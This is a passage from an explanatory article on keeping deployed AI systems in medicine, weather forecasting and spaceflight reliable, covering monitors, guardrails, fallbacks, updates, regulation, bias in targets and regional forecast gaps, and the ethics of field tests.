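Medicine needs the most new information, although some of it should be easy to collect. Software can record how often it is used and save its version number with each result. Finding the causes of incidents takes more work. Babic and colleagues want independent investigators to examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report, but the FDA may struggle to support this. Tuoi Tre News reported that one of the FDA's main units for assessing AI devices lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025, although a government spokesperson said the agency was still recruiting.

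Hospitals could estimate the share of failures that go unreported by checking a random sample of uses. Suppose a device has 100,000 uses and 25 reported failures. If reviewers check 2,000 uses and find 10 failures, the failure rate is about 0.5%, which implies roughly 500 failures in all, of which users reported about one in 20. Ten failures give only a rough estimate, but a far better one than the 0.025% implied by the reports alone. The method doesn't work for very rare failures. If a device fails once in 10,000 uses, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one, and hospitals would probably still learn of such a failure first from an incident report.

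## Monitoring, fallbacks and updates

Most incident reports describe harm that has already happened. A resilient system reduces such harm by keeping its essential functions within safe limits when a component fails. A system can be more resilient than another even if it is less accurate. Suppose one diagnostic system is wrong about 5% of patients and nothing catches its errors, while another is wrong about 10% but a second check catches four-fifths of those errors. The second system lets through only 2 errors per 100 patients, compared with 5 for the first. InnoCube's solar panels made the satellite resilient in this sense because they allowed it to survive a bad controller.

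Engineers and hospitals mainly use four mechanisms to make an AI system more resilient, and each can fail in its own way:

| Mechanism | Purpose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Detects unfamiliar inputs or falling performance | It misses failures on familiar inputs, or raises so many false alarms that people ignore it |
| Guardrail | Limits or changes the AI's outputs | It enforces the wrong limit, or relies on the same faulty sensor as the AI |
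| Fallback | Hands the task to a simpler system or a person | It has the same fault as the AI, or the person is out of practice |
| Update | Replaces or retrains the model | It introduces faults that earlier tests could not have found |

A guardrail that enforces the wrong limit can degrade a model's output. When Sarauer and colleagues forced each grid cell in the ICON climate model to conserve water, the runs stayed stable but the simulated clouds got worse.

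A monitor also needs a fallback to be useful. The sepsis model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction, which leaves the decision to the clinician. These patients' outcomes depend on whether someone examines them, as with the patients in the Thai eye clinics whose photographs were rejected.

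### Runtime assurance on a spacecraft

Runtime assurance is a separate mechanism that checks an AI controller's commands during operation and changes or replaces unsafe ones. Hobbs and colleagues describe two main types. A switching system hands control to a backup when it predicts a safety violation. Some backups only put the spacecraft in a safe state, for example by turning its solar panels towards the Sun and contacting the ground, while others are simpler controllers that can finish the task. A filtering system leaves the AI in control and changes its commands only as much as safety requires.

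In simplified form, a filter chooses the command u that is closest to the AI's command, u(AI), and still meets a safety condition:

minimise (u − u(AI))², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Here h is the safety margin, dh/dt is how fast the command would change it, and α is a constant that engineers choose. The CubeSat in the study by Hobbs and colleagues had to keep a sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun. If the sensor is 50 degrees away, the margin is 5 degrees. With α = 0.1 per second, the satellite may then turn the sensor towards the Sun at up to 0.5 degrees per second. The filter leaves a command of 0.3 degrees per second unchanged but reduces a command of 2 to 0.5. The maximum permitted speed falls to 0.1 degrees per second at a margin of 1 degree, and to zero when the sensor is 45 degrees from the Sun.

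This example assumes that the satellite can change its speed instantly. A real satellite keeps turning for a while, so some guardrails calculate its motion several seconds ahead and check whether it would stay within the limits.

The choice of guardrail also depends on which part of the control system the AI replaces. A filter of this kind needs access to low-level commands, such as the force a motor should produce, but the CubeSat's network only chose target directions. Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers can adjust requests at that level or switch to a backup, but that such guardrails tend to intervene when they don't need to.

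No guardrail can enforce limits that contradict each other. The CubeSat could not keep to both its pointing limit and its Sun limit when the Sun came too close to the target direction, so engineers have to decide beforehand which limit the satellite may break. A guardrail also relies on accurate measurements. If the satellite's estimate of its orientation is wrong by 10 degrees, the guardrail could calculate that the sensor is pointing 45 degrees from the Sun when the true angle is 35, and allow it.

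Hobbs and colleagues report flight results for the CubeSat's network and watchdog, but they leave the performance of the guardrails to future work.

### A warning before the pointing failure

The watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model that estimates the network's performance from its internal activity. BetterNet's developers fitted it to simulations, where they knew whether the satellite had met its requirements. It produces a predicted probability that the satellite will meet both the pointing and the Sun requirement, and an outlier score that is high when conditions differ from those in the simulations.

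On the flight data, the watchdog's performance prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The outlier score stayed low throughout because the simulations had included similar situations, in which the network also had trouble. A monitor that checked only for unfamiliar inputs would therefore have missed the problem.

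The result is promising, but it comes from one event in one flight. Hobbs and colleagues show that the prediction fell, but they give no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate. The cause was also unusually predictable. Engineers can calculate the Sun's position in advance, so a simple rule based on the angle between the Sun and the target might have given the same warning.

It is also unclear how an operator should have responded to the warning. The network was right to turn the sensor away to protect it from the Sun. If no orientation could satisfy both requirements at that point, switching to another controller would not have helped. The warning would still have been useful to someone planning to use the sensor's data.

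### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Hospital staff are often the first to notice that a model has become a problem. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused alerts from Epic's sepsis model because nurses had reported that there were too many.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the numbers supported the nurses. They compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in four health systems, including Michigan's:

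| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The nurses were right about the workload, but the table doesn't show that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If all 953 patients with alerts had stayed and only patients without alerts had left, the share would have risen to about 14%. The cancellations could therefore explain part of the increase in the share, but not the 43% rise in the number of alerts. The rest could have come from dangerously ill COVID-19 patients, false alarms, or both.

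Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that even correct alerts might not have helped, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. Michigan therefore had a good reason to pause the alerts without knowing whether the model was failing. But when alerts are paused, staff also lose the correct ones and must rely on their own judgement when they may be overwhelmed.

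An automatic check of the number of alerts might have been only slightly faster than the nurses. In the eight weeks before the first case, the average share of patients with an alert stayed between 9% and 10%. It was 11% in the second week of the outbreak and 15% in the third. A rule that flagged any weekly average above 12% would have triggered at the end of the third week, at most a few days before Michigan acted. A daily check could have worked faster but would have produced more false alarms.

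Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts without switching a model off. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a hypothetical rule that silences repeated alerts about a patient for eight hours. The rule greatly reduced alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. Such a rule cannot make the first alert more accurate.

### Why outcomes arrive too late

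The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with what happened. But as in a silent trial, a hospital may have to wait weeks or months for the outcomes. Successful treatment also changes those outcomes, which can make a good model appear to get worse.

Even without delay, a hospital needs enough cases to distinguish a real decline from chance. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. With 50 cases of the illness, a statistical test could have about a 90% chance of detecting the fall and a 3% risk of a false alarm. A hospital that sees five cases a week would need ten weeks to collect 50, and in that time the model would miss about 20 patients, 10 more than at 80% sensitivity.

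Other signals are available immediately, such as the share of missing inputs or the delay before a test result reaches the model. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) studied four AI systems in use at one large healthcare organisation and found that none kept the performance it had shown in validation. Their calibration drifted, often before any detectable change in how well they ranked patients. Missing inputs and late data gave early warning of the decline, which was more closely linked to changes in how staff recorded and delivered data than to changes in the patients.

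This fits the Toronto kidney model, which failed because of a file format rather than anything about the children. But Kopanitsa's study covers only four systems and excluded any that the organisation had retrained or adjusted. It therefore shows what can happen to models nobody maintains, and it cannot establish that the changes in data caused the decline.

Monitors can also look for changes in images before anyone knows the correct diagnosis. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* tested this on 186,266 retinal photographs and found that effective tools exist for detecting clinically relevant shifts. But the shifts were simulated, and the study recommends further testing on shifts that a deployed system has encountered.

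Adding more monitors increases the number of false alarms. If a hospital checks five signals for each of 20 models every week, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one false alarm a week. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for formal statistical tests that need few confirmed outcomes. They also want hospitals to test separately for changes in the data and for falling performance. This makes sense because data can change without harming a model. For example, the average age of a hospital's patients might rise without making the model less accurate. Retraining the model after every such change would be unnecessary and possibly risky.

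### How many hospitals monitor their models

In a 2024 survey of US hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most of them (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Another 18% of respondents did not know, which is surprising because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

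The 79% probably overstates how many hospitals monitor their models continuously. The question covered any evaluation after launch, so a hospital that had checked a model once could answer yes. About half of the hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for non-response, but hospitals with well-organised monitoring may still have been more willing to take part.

In daily practice, however, monitoring of radiology AI often relies on informal feedback, audits of past cases and incident reports, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into clinical use since 2019, but Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, found few published reports of practical experience with monitoring to draw on. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered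 AI health tools included a manufacturer's plan for surveillance after deployment.

Monitoring may also become harder as hospitals adopt generative AI. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024, and that the most common use was writing notes from recorded consultations. A hospital can check a sepsis prediction against what later happened to the patient, but to check a consultation note, someone has to listen to the recording, if the hospital has kept it.

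Replacing people with AI can remove a way of monitoring the AI as well as a fallback. When radiologists read every chest X-ray, a hospital can compare their reports with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this check disappears if the AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists continue to read a random selection of those X-rays. This would also give radiologists some practice, although a small sample of mostly normal images may not keep them skilled enough to take over from the AI.

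### Physics-based forecasts as a fallback

Weather centres have a better fallback than most hospitals. ECMWF runs the physics-based IFS alongside the AI-based AIFS, so forecasters can use the IFS if the AIFS fails.

The fallback is most useful where AI models are weakest, such as in forecasting record winds or, for at least one early model, cyclones stronger than any in its training data. The best AI ensembles forecast record heat at least as well as the fallback does, so switching could make those forecasts worse.

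Running both systems takes more computing and staff time than running one. Forecasters also need a rule for when the two disagree. If they issue a flood warning whenever either system predicts a flood, they will miss fewer floods but raise more false alarms. If each system wrongly predicts a flood on 5% of dry days, and their mistakes are independent, forecasters will issue false warnings on almost 10% of dry days.

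The two systems are also less independent than they seem, because the AIFS starts from the IFS's analysis of current conditions. ECMWF makes this analysis by correcting a short physics-based forecast with new observations. An error in the analysis affects both systems, so they may agree on a wrong forecast.

Suppose, for illustration, that each system fails on its own in one run out of 200, and that the analysis they share is badly wrong in one run out of 1,000. If their own faults were the only problem, both systems would fail together in one run out of 40,000. With the shared analysis, they fail together in about one run out of 1,000. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the analysis, so improving either forecasting model would hardly reduce them.

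ECMWF could save computing time by ending its long physics-based forecasts and keeping only the short ones it needs for the analysis. The AIFS would still run, but forecasters would have no long physics-based forecast to compare it with or fall back on. Switching off the IFS entirely would leave the AIFS without the analysis it starts from. Some researchers are developing AI models that forecast directly from observations, which could eventually remove this dependence.

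### Updating a model in orbit

An update can fix a fault, but earlier test results apply to the old model. Suppose an old model is right in 90% of cases and its replacement in 92%. If they have no mistakes in common, the new model is wrong in 8% of all cases, all of which the old model got right. Users who had learned when to distrust the old model would then trust the new one in cases it gets wrong. An update can also introduce a new fault, as happened with ECMWF's false rain.

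Mission Persistence is a satellite project designed to test regular updates. In *Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations* (2025), Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues from the Canadian company Mission Control describe how it should work:

1. The satellite photographs the Earth, and an onboard model classifies the images, for example as water, cloud or snow.
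2. The satellite sends images and results to the ground.
3. People or other models label the new images, and a person reviews the labels.
4. Mission Control retrains the model on the ground and tests it.
5. Operators upload only the parts of the model that have changed, because the satellite can receive little data.

SpIRIT retrained its model on board, which needs even less communication, but retraining on the ground leaves more time for tests. Hobbs and colleagues expect that spacecraft learning in orbit will have to rely heavily on watchdogs and guardrails, because engineers cannot test each new version thoroughly before the spacecraft uses it.

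Before a model is uploaded, Mission Control checks that the training images resemble the satellite's own images and include every class. The model must get at least 70% of test images right and run on a copy of the flight hardware. The team also tests the model on images from another satellite with the same type of camera. SpIRIT's developers might have caught the problem with their cloud detector this way.

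The 70% threshold is fairly low. The model prepared before launch classified 86.9% of its test images correctly, so an update could be 16 percentage points worse and still meet the threshold. The team also compares candidates and examines results for each class, which should catch such a decline if the test images resemble those from orbit.

In a rehearsal, Bonham-Carter and colleagues divided existing images by season and retrained the model on one season after another, and its performance generally improved. But they acknowledge that the images were not a true time sequence, and that by the third season the model had seen 75% of the training data. The improvement may therefore have come from having more data rather than from adapting to change.

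The planned test in orbit is stronger because Mission Control intends to compare updated models with models it freezes after the initial checks. If only the updated models improve, clearer skies or easier scenes cannot explain the improvement. Werner (2025) reported in *Mission Control offers in-orbit testbed for AI models* that the satellite launched in June 2025 and was still going through its initial checks that August. Mission Control's *Canada’s Giant Leap for AI in Space* describes the launch and the aims but gives no results of the comparison, so the benefit of regular updates in orbit remains unproven.

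### Rules for changing medical AI

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to ask the FDA to review it again. This discourages risky changes, but it can also delay fixes to a model whose performance is falling. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan must describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

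For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain an X-ray model for a new brand of scanner and release the update without a new application, as long as the model's sensitivity on a fixed set of test images stays at or above 90%. The company would have to apply again if it wanted the model to detect a different disease.

The protection depends on the test in the plan. Suppose the test set contains 200 images with the disease, and each retrained model has a true sensitivity of 88%. Each model has about a 22% chance of scoring 90% or higher on the test by luck. If the company tries five versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is more than 70%. A good plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images for the final version.

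*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that the EU's Medical Device Regulation makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their devices after sale. Manufacturers know how their models work, which outside auditors may not. But hospitals hold much of the information manufacturers need, such as later diagnoses and changes in equipment, so monitoring is hard without their cooperation.

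These rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device. A hospital may also use a language model that its supplier can change. Zhou (2026) warns in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a new version of such a model can alter an assistant's behaviour even if nobody has changed the surrounding code. Hospitals can reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to announce new versions in advance and by testing each one on a fixed set of questions before clinicians use it.

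## Ethical choices in models and in field tests

Approving a plan that lets a company update its X-ray model as long as sensitivity stays at 90% means accepting that the model will miss one ill patient in ten. Tests can show whether a model meets that standard, but not whether the standard is acceptable.

"Ethical modelling" has no single technical meaning. *Adoption of ethical principles for machine learning in the meteorological domain* lists reliability, safety and security, fairness, and transparency as the core of trustworthy AI in weather forecasting, but these broad aims can conflict. Here, ethical modelling means stating the value choices behind what a model predicts, which errors its developers accept and whom they test it on.

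### When a forecast justifies action

Suppose a town can spend C on flood protection and so avoid a loss of L. If it acts, it pays C whether or not the flood comes. If it does nothing, it loses L when the flood comes and nothing otherwise, which averages p · L over many forecasts that give a flood probability of p. Acting is therefore cheaper when

C < p · L, or p > C/L

This is the cost-loss rule. With C = 1 and L = 20, the town should act whenever the probability exceeds 5%. Just above that threshold, about 19 of every 20 precautions will prove unnecessary, but 20 precautions cost no more than one flood. Real thresholds can be this low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* cites estimates of 3% for drying raisins and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter.

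The same forecast can justify different actions. Suppose two communities each face a 10% chance of a flood that would cost them 20:

| | Cost of protection | Threshold | Act at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with its own flood barriers | 1 | 5% | Yes |
| Village that must hire transport and leave its harvest | 4 | 20% | No |

Both decisions are right under the rule. If the government paid three-quarters of the village's protection cost, the village's threshold would also fall to 5%. A more accurate forecast wouldn't make protection cheaper. A weather service that publishes the probability lets each community apply its own threshold, rather than choosing one for everyone by issuing only yes-or-no warnings.

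The rule assumes that protection works completely. If protection prevented only half of the town's loss, the threshold would double to 10%. The rule is also based only on average costs. A family that could never recover from a flood may reasonably act at a lower probability, and Richardson thinks most users are probably averse to risk in this way. But the same family may be unable to afford protection.

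*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) points out that losses can include human suffering, but that the rule works only if someone expresses those losses as a number. If officials counted only damage to buildings, a district of cheap houses would have a small L and therefore a high threshold. Its residents would get fewer warnings than people in a richer district who faced the same risk to their lives.

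False alarms can also change how people respond to the next warning. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith apply the rule to the fable, where C is the cost to the villagers of each run to help. They suggest that the boy's mistake may have been overestimating how rational the villagers were. If a low threshold causes so many false alarms that half the residents stop responding, a higher one might protect more people. In hospitals, too, a sepsis alert that is right one time in eight is worth answering if catching a case prevents a loss more than eight times the cost of a check, but the benefit lasts only while nurses still take the alerts seriously.

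Even a standard accuracy score involves a choice about whose decisions matter. The Brier score can be rescaled so that 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than knowing how often the event usually occurs. Richardson explains that this rescaled score equals the overall value of the forecasts to users whose thresholds for acting are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Someone who acts only when the probability reaches 90% therefore counts as much as someone who acts at 5%, although low thresholds are probably more common. For heavy rain in the winter of 2001–02, ECMWF's five-day ensemble forecasts scored only 0.06 on this scale, yet users with the most suitable thresholds, all of them low, could have gained about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast.

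### Health-care cost as a stand-in for illness

Developers also have to choose what a model predicts. US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm of this kind and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health-care costs instead of illness. Because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on Black patients.

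Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one's care will cost $10,000 next year and the other's $6,000, because the second has trouble getting appointments. If a programme gives extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only the first patient gets it. An algorithm that predicted both costs correctly would show no error in a held-out test. More data from the same health system wouldn't solve the problem.

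*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The study is now a common example in writing on medical AI. Other developers have changed questionable targets; Epic, for example, stopped training its sepsis model on billing codes. But a target based on illness can have a similar flaw. If developers measured illness by counting recorded diagnoses, people who rarely see a doctor would look healthier than they are.

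### Differences between regions

Weather forecasts are less accurate in some parts of the world than in others. A team led by Ciira wa Maina in Kenya ran GraphCast and compared its forecasts with measurements from more than 100 African weather observatories. Russo (2026) reports that the errors in rainfall and temperature were about twice as large as is typical for Europe. Physics-based forecasts have a gap too, so this doesn't show that AI caused it. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte et al., 2026) cites research in which seven-day temperature forecasts for rich countries were more accurate than one-day forecasts for poor ones.

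AI could still widen the gap if its improvements went mainly to rich countries. *Whose weather is it?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2025) compared the AIFS with ECMWF's physics-based forecast. The AIFS was better across most regions and income groups, but on average it worked best in densely populated areas with high incomes. *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* (Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti, 2025) made a similar comparison for temperatures in the summer of 2025 and found only a weak link with wealth. Mountains in the northern hemisphere and oceans in the southern hemisphere had more influence. But the study covered only the middle latitudes, which leaves out most of the world's poorest countries.

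Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, found the opposite pattern. They tested six AI models on 2020 weather, and every model had larger errors in richer countries when forecasting two or more days ahead. One likely reason is that temperatures change more from day to day outside the tropics, where many rich countries lie. Suppose temperatures typically differ from the seasonal average by 1 degree in a tropical town and 6 degrees in a northern one, and forecasts are typically off by 0.9 and 2 degrees. The tropical forecast has the smaller error, but it is barely better than predicting the seasonal average every day.

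The choice of reference data matters too. Masi and Balestriero scored all six models against their training data, ERA5, which is less reliable where observations are scarce. They also looked at temperature and pressure patterns well above the ground rather than rainfall, which matters more to many farmers. The African comparison used actual measurements, so it is better evidence of what people there experience.

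Mozaffari and colleagues suggest that training favours regions with plenty of data. This seems doubtful for models trained on ERA5, which has a value for every grid cell, including those without a weather station. Developers usually weight errors by area, so a square kilometre of central Africa counts as much as one of France. If forecasts are worse for central Africa, poorer data is a more likely cause than a lower weight. Weighting by area is still a value choice, because it counts an empty stretch of ocean as much as a city of the same size. Olivetti and Messori propose giving more weight to places that currently get worse forecasts, but extra weight cannot correct errors in the training data.

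Maina hopes to retrain GraphCast on regional data, which would require a supercomputer like the one in Switzerland that his team used for the first study. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) warns that cheaper computing doesn't reduce the need for observations, because AI models seem to lose skill at least as fast as physics-based ones when observations become sparse. Current global AI models also have grids of about 25 km, too coarse for the storms that bring much of Africa's rain.

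AI can also do well in poorer regions. The same paper cites comparisons in which machine learning matched or beat physics-based rainfall forecasts over northern tropical Africa. *MAUSAM* found that AI models' forecasts agreed reasonably well with Indian rain gauge readings during the monsoon, although GraphCast substantially underestimated extreme rain.

### Differences between patients and hospitals

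Medical models can also perform differently from one hospital to another, as both versions of Epic's sepsis model did. Differences between groups of patients can be harder to detect because a small group has little effect on the average. If a group makes up 5% of ill patients, and a model catches 60% of cases in that group but 90% of all others, its overall sensitivity is 88.5%.

To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, researchers need roughly 140 ill patients. If a group makes up 5% of ill patients, a hospital would need data on about 2,800 ill patients to include that many from the group. Toronto's second silent trial of its kidney model included only six scans of obstructed kidneys from girls. Hospitals could combine their data or recruit more patients from small groups. Otherwise, a finding of no difference between groups may only mean that the study was too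 small to detect one.

### Values in climate projections

Many scientists and philosophers hold that moral and political values should not influence scientific conclusions. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, defines this value-free ideal as avoiding such judgements, as far as possible, in genuinely scientific choices. *To hedge or not to hedge* explains how the argument from inductive risk challenges this ideal: scientists are never certain, so they need values to justify accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. How much evidence they need depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

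For example, a coastal city asks whether the sea will rise by more than a metre this century. A scientist who puts the chance at 8% might answer "no". But if a sea wall costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, the city should build it at any probability above 5%. The scientist who answers "no" has in effect made the city's decision.

One reply is that the scientist should report the 8% and let the city apply its own threshold. *To hedge or not to hedge* describes how the philosopher Gregor Betz uses this reply to defend the value-free ideal, and notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already reports uncertainty in similar ways. This approach is also practical, because a scientist couldn't choose one answer that suits insurers, farmers and dam builders, who may all use the same projection but face different consequences from a mistake.

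According to Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Eric Winsberg objects that social values unavoidably influence probabilities based on climate models, such as the 8%. Modellers decide which processes to represent in detail and which observations a model should match most closely, and those decisions can reflect what they or their funders consider important. Suppose one team weights every climate model equally and gets 8%, while another excludes models that simulate the past poorly and gets 3%. Both methods are defensible, but the city would build the wall only if it relied on the first team's estimate.

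Parker thinks Winsberg exaggerates the influence of social values, although she accepts that neither of her two objections wholly defeats his conclusion. Modellers may choose a method because the code already exists or their computer can run it. They can also report a coarser estimate, such as 3–8%, that covers several defensible methods. A city with a threshold of 1% should then build the wall, and one with a threshold of 20% should not, whichever team is right. Only cities with thresholds between 3% and 8% get no clear answer. Scientists can therefore check how much their choices matter by varying them and seeing whether anyone's decision changes.

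A city with a threshold of 5% would still need advice. Frisch (2020) argues in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets* that hedging can violate a reasonable ethical principle against passing the buck, which says that scientists ought to offer their own judgement in some situations. An official who receives only a range may have to guess which end is more credible, although the scientist is better qualified to judge.

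*Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a position between these views, arguing that scientists can leave value judgements to others if their choice of method adds little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the results. The paper concludes that climate science doesn't fit these conditions well. Weather forecasting seems to fit them better, because forecasters can soon check their probabilities against the weather.

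### Patients who did not choose the test

Any field test involves some risk, but releasing an untested system can expose far more people. Suppose a medical tool seriously harms one patient in 500. A trial with 2,500 patients would harm about five of them, while using the tool on 400,000 patients without a trial would harm about 800. This is a strong argument for trials, but the people who bear the risk are not always those who benefit. In a study in Thailand, some patients made unnecessary journeys because photographs were unreadable, while the benefits may have gone mainly to later patients.

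*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* reports that an expert panel agreed that AI trials differ from other trials, but disagreed about how much and whether they need a new ethical framework. One concern was that clinicians may not understand an AI tool's limitations, which would make it hard for them to explain the risks to patients.

*Artificial intelligence in trauma care* describes a framework by Rose and Shapiro for deciding whether patients must give full informed consent or only be notified. Systems that act autonomously or significantly change standard care need consent, while notification is enough for tools that only support a clinician. The decision depends on the system's autonomy, how far it departs from normal practice, how much it interacts with the patient, the clinical risk and the administrative burden.

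By these criteria, a silent trial would rarely need individual consent, because the hidden outputs don't affect care. But it still uses patients' data. *Barriers to and Facilitators of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Health Care* reports that the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google DeepMind the personal data of about 1.6 million patients, without their consent, to test a way of detecting kidney injury. A patient may reasonably object to such use of their data even if the test could not change any treatment.

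Requiring consent from every patient could distort the results, because the sickest are often unable to give it. Suppose a model catches 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones, and a hospital has 50 of each. The model's sensitivity across all 100 patients is 82.5%. If only 10 of the severe patients and 40 of the mild ones consent, the measured sensitivity would be about 75%. A reasonable compromise may be to tell all patients about the trial, let them opt out, and have an ethics committee review how the hospital protects their data.

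### Acting on a hidden alert

Suppose a model in a silent trial predicts that a patient will collapse within hours. The treating team cannot see the warning, but a researcher could. A doctor who knew of such a danger would have to act, and a patient could die if a correct warning is hidden. But the trial is meant to find out whether the warnings are reliable, and acting on wrong ones can harm patients. Acting on the outputs of Toronto's faulty kidney model, for example, could have led to painful and unnecessary tests for infants.

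The case for hiding alerts can weaken as results come in. Suppose 30 of the first 200 alerts were correct, and staff had already recognised the illness in 24 of those 30 patients. Showing the alerts could have helped at most the other six, or 3% of patients with an alert. By the cost-loss rule, showing them would be worthwhile if the harm prevented in each of the six was more than about 33 times the cost of a check. An independent committee could review the results at fixed dates and decide whether to end the silent phase, using a rule the hospital had set beforehand.

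If a model marks a collapsed lung on a scan, a radiologist can check within minutes whether it is right. A silent trial could send alerts that are this easy to verify to a doctor outside the research team and analyse those patients separately. A prediction that someone will develop sepsis tomorrow is much harder to check, so it gives less reason to interrupt care.

### Risk to other spacecraft

The owners of nearby satellites have even less say than patients, because they may not know that a test is taking place. Their risk depends mainly on what the AI controls. Reaction wheels can turn a satellite but cannot move it into another orbit, so LeLaR's experiments posed little direct danger to others. A learned controller that fires thrusters close to another spacecraft could cause a collision, and the debris could hit satellites whose owners had no part in the test.

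An operator that counts only its own losses may take too much risk. In an invented example, a test is worth €1 million to the operator and has a 5% chance of destroying its €5 million satellite. The expected loss is €0.25 million, so the test looks worthwhile to the operator. But if the test also has a 0.5% chance of causing €300 million of damage to others, the expected harm to them is €1.5 million, which is more than the test is worth. Real probabilities would be hard to estimate for a controller that has never flown.

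Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country has to pay for damage to another country's spacecraft in orbit only if it was at fault, which may be hard to prove when a neural network chose the command. This makes preventing damage especially important. Operators can test far from other spacecraft and in low orbits, where air resistance removes most debris sooner. They can also tell other operators about the test in advance. Runtime assurance can block commands that would bring the satellites closer than a minimum distance, which should allow for errors in their estimated positions.
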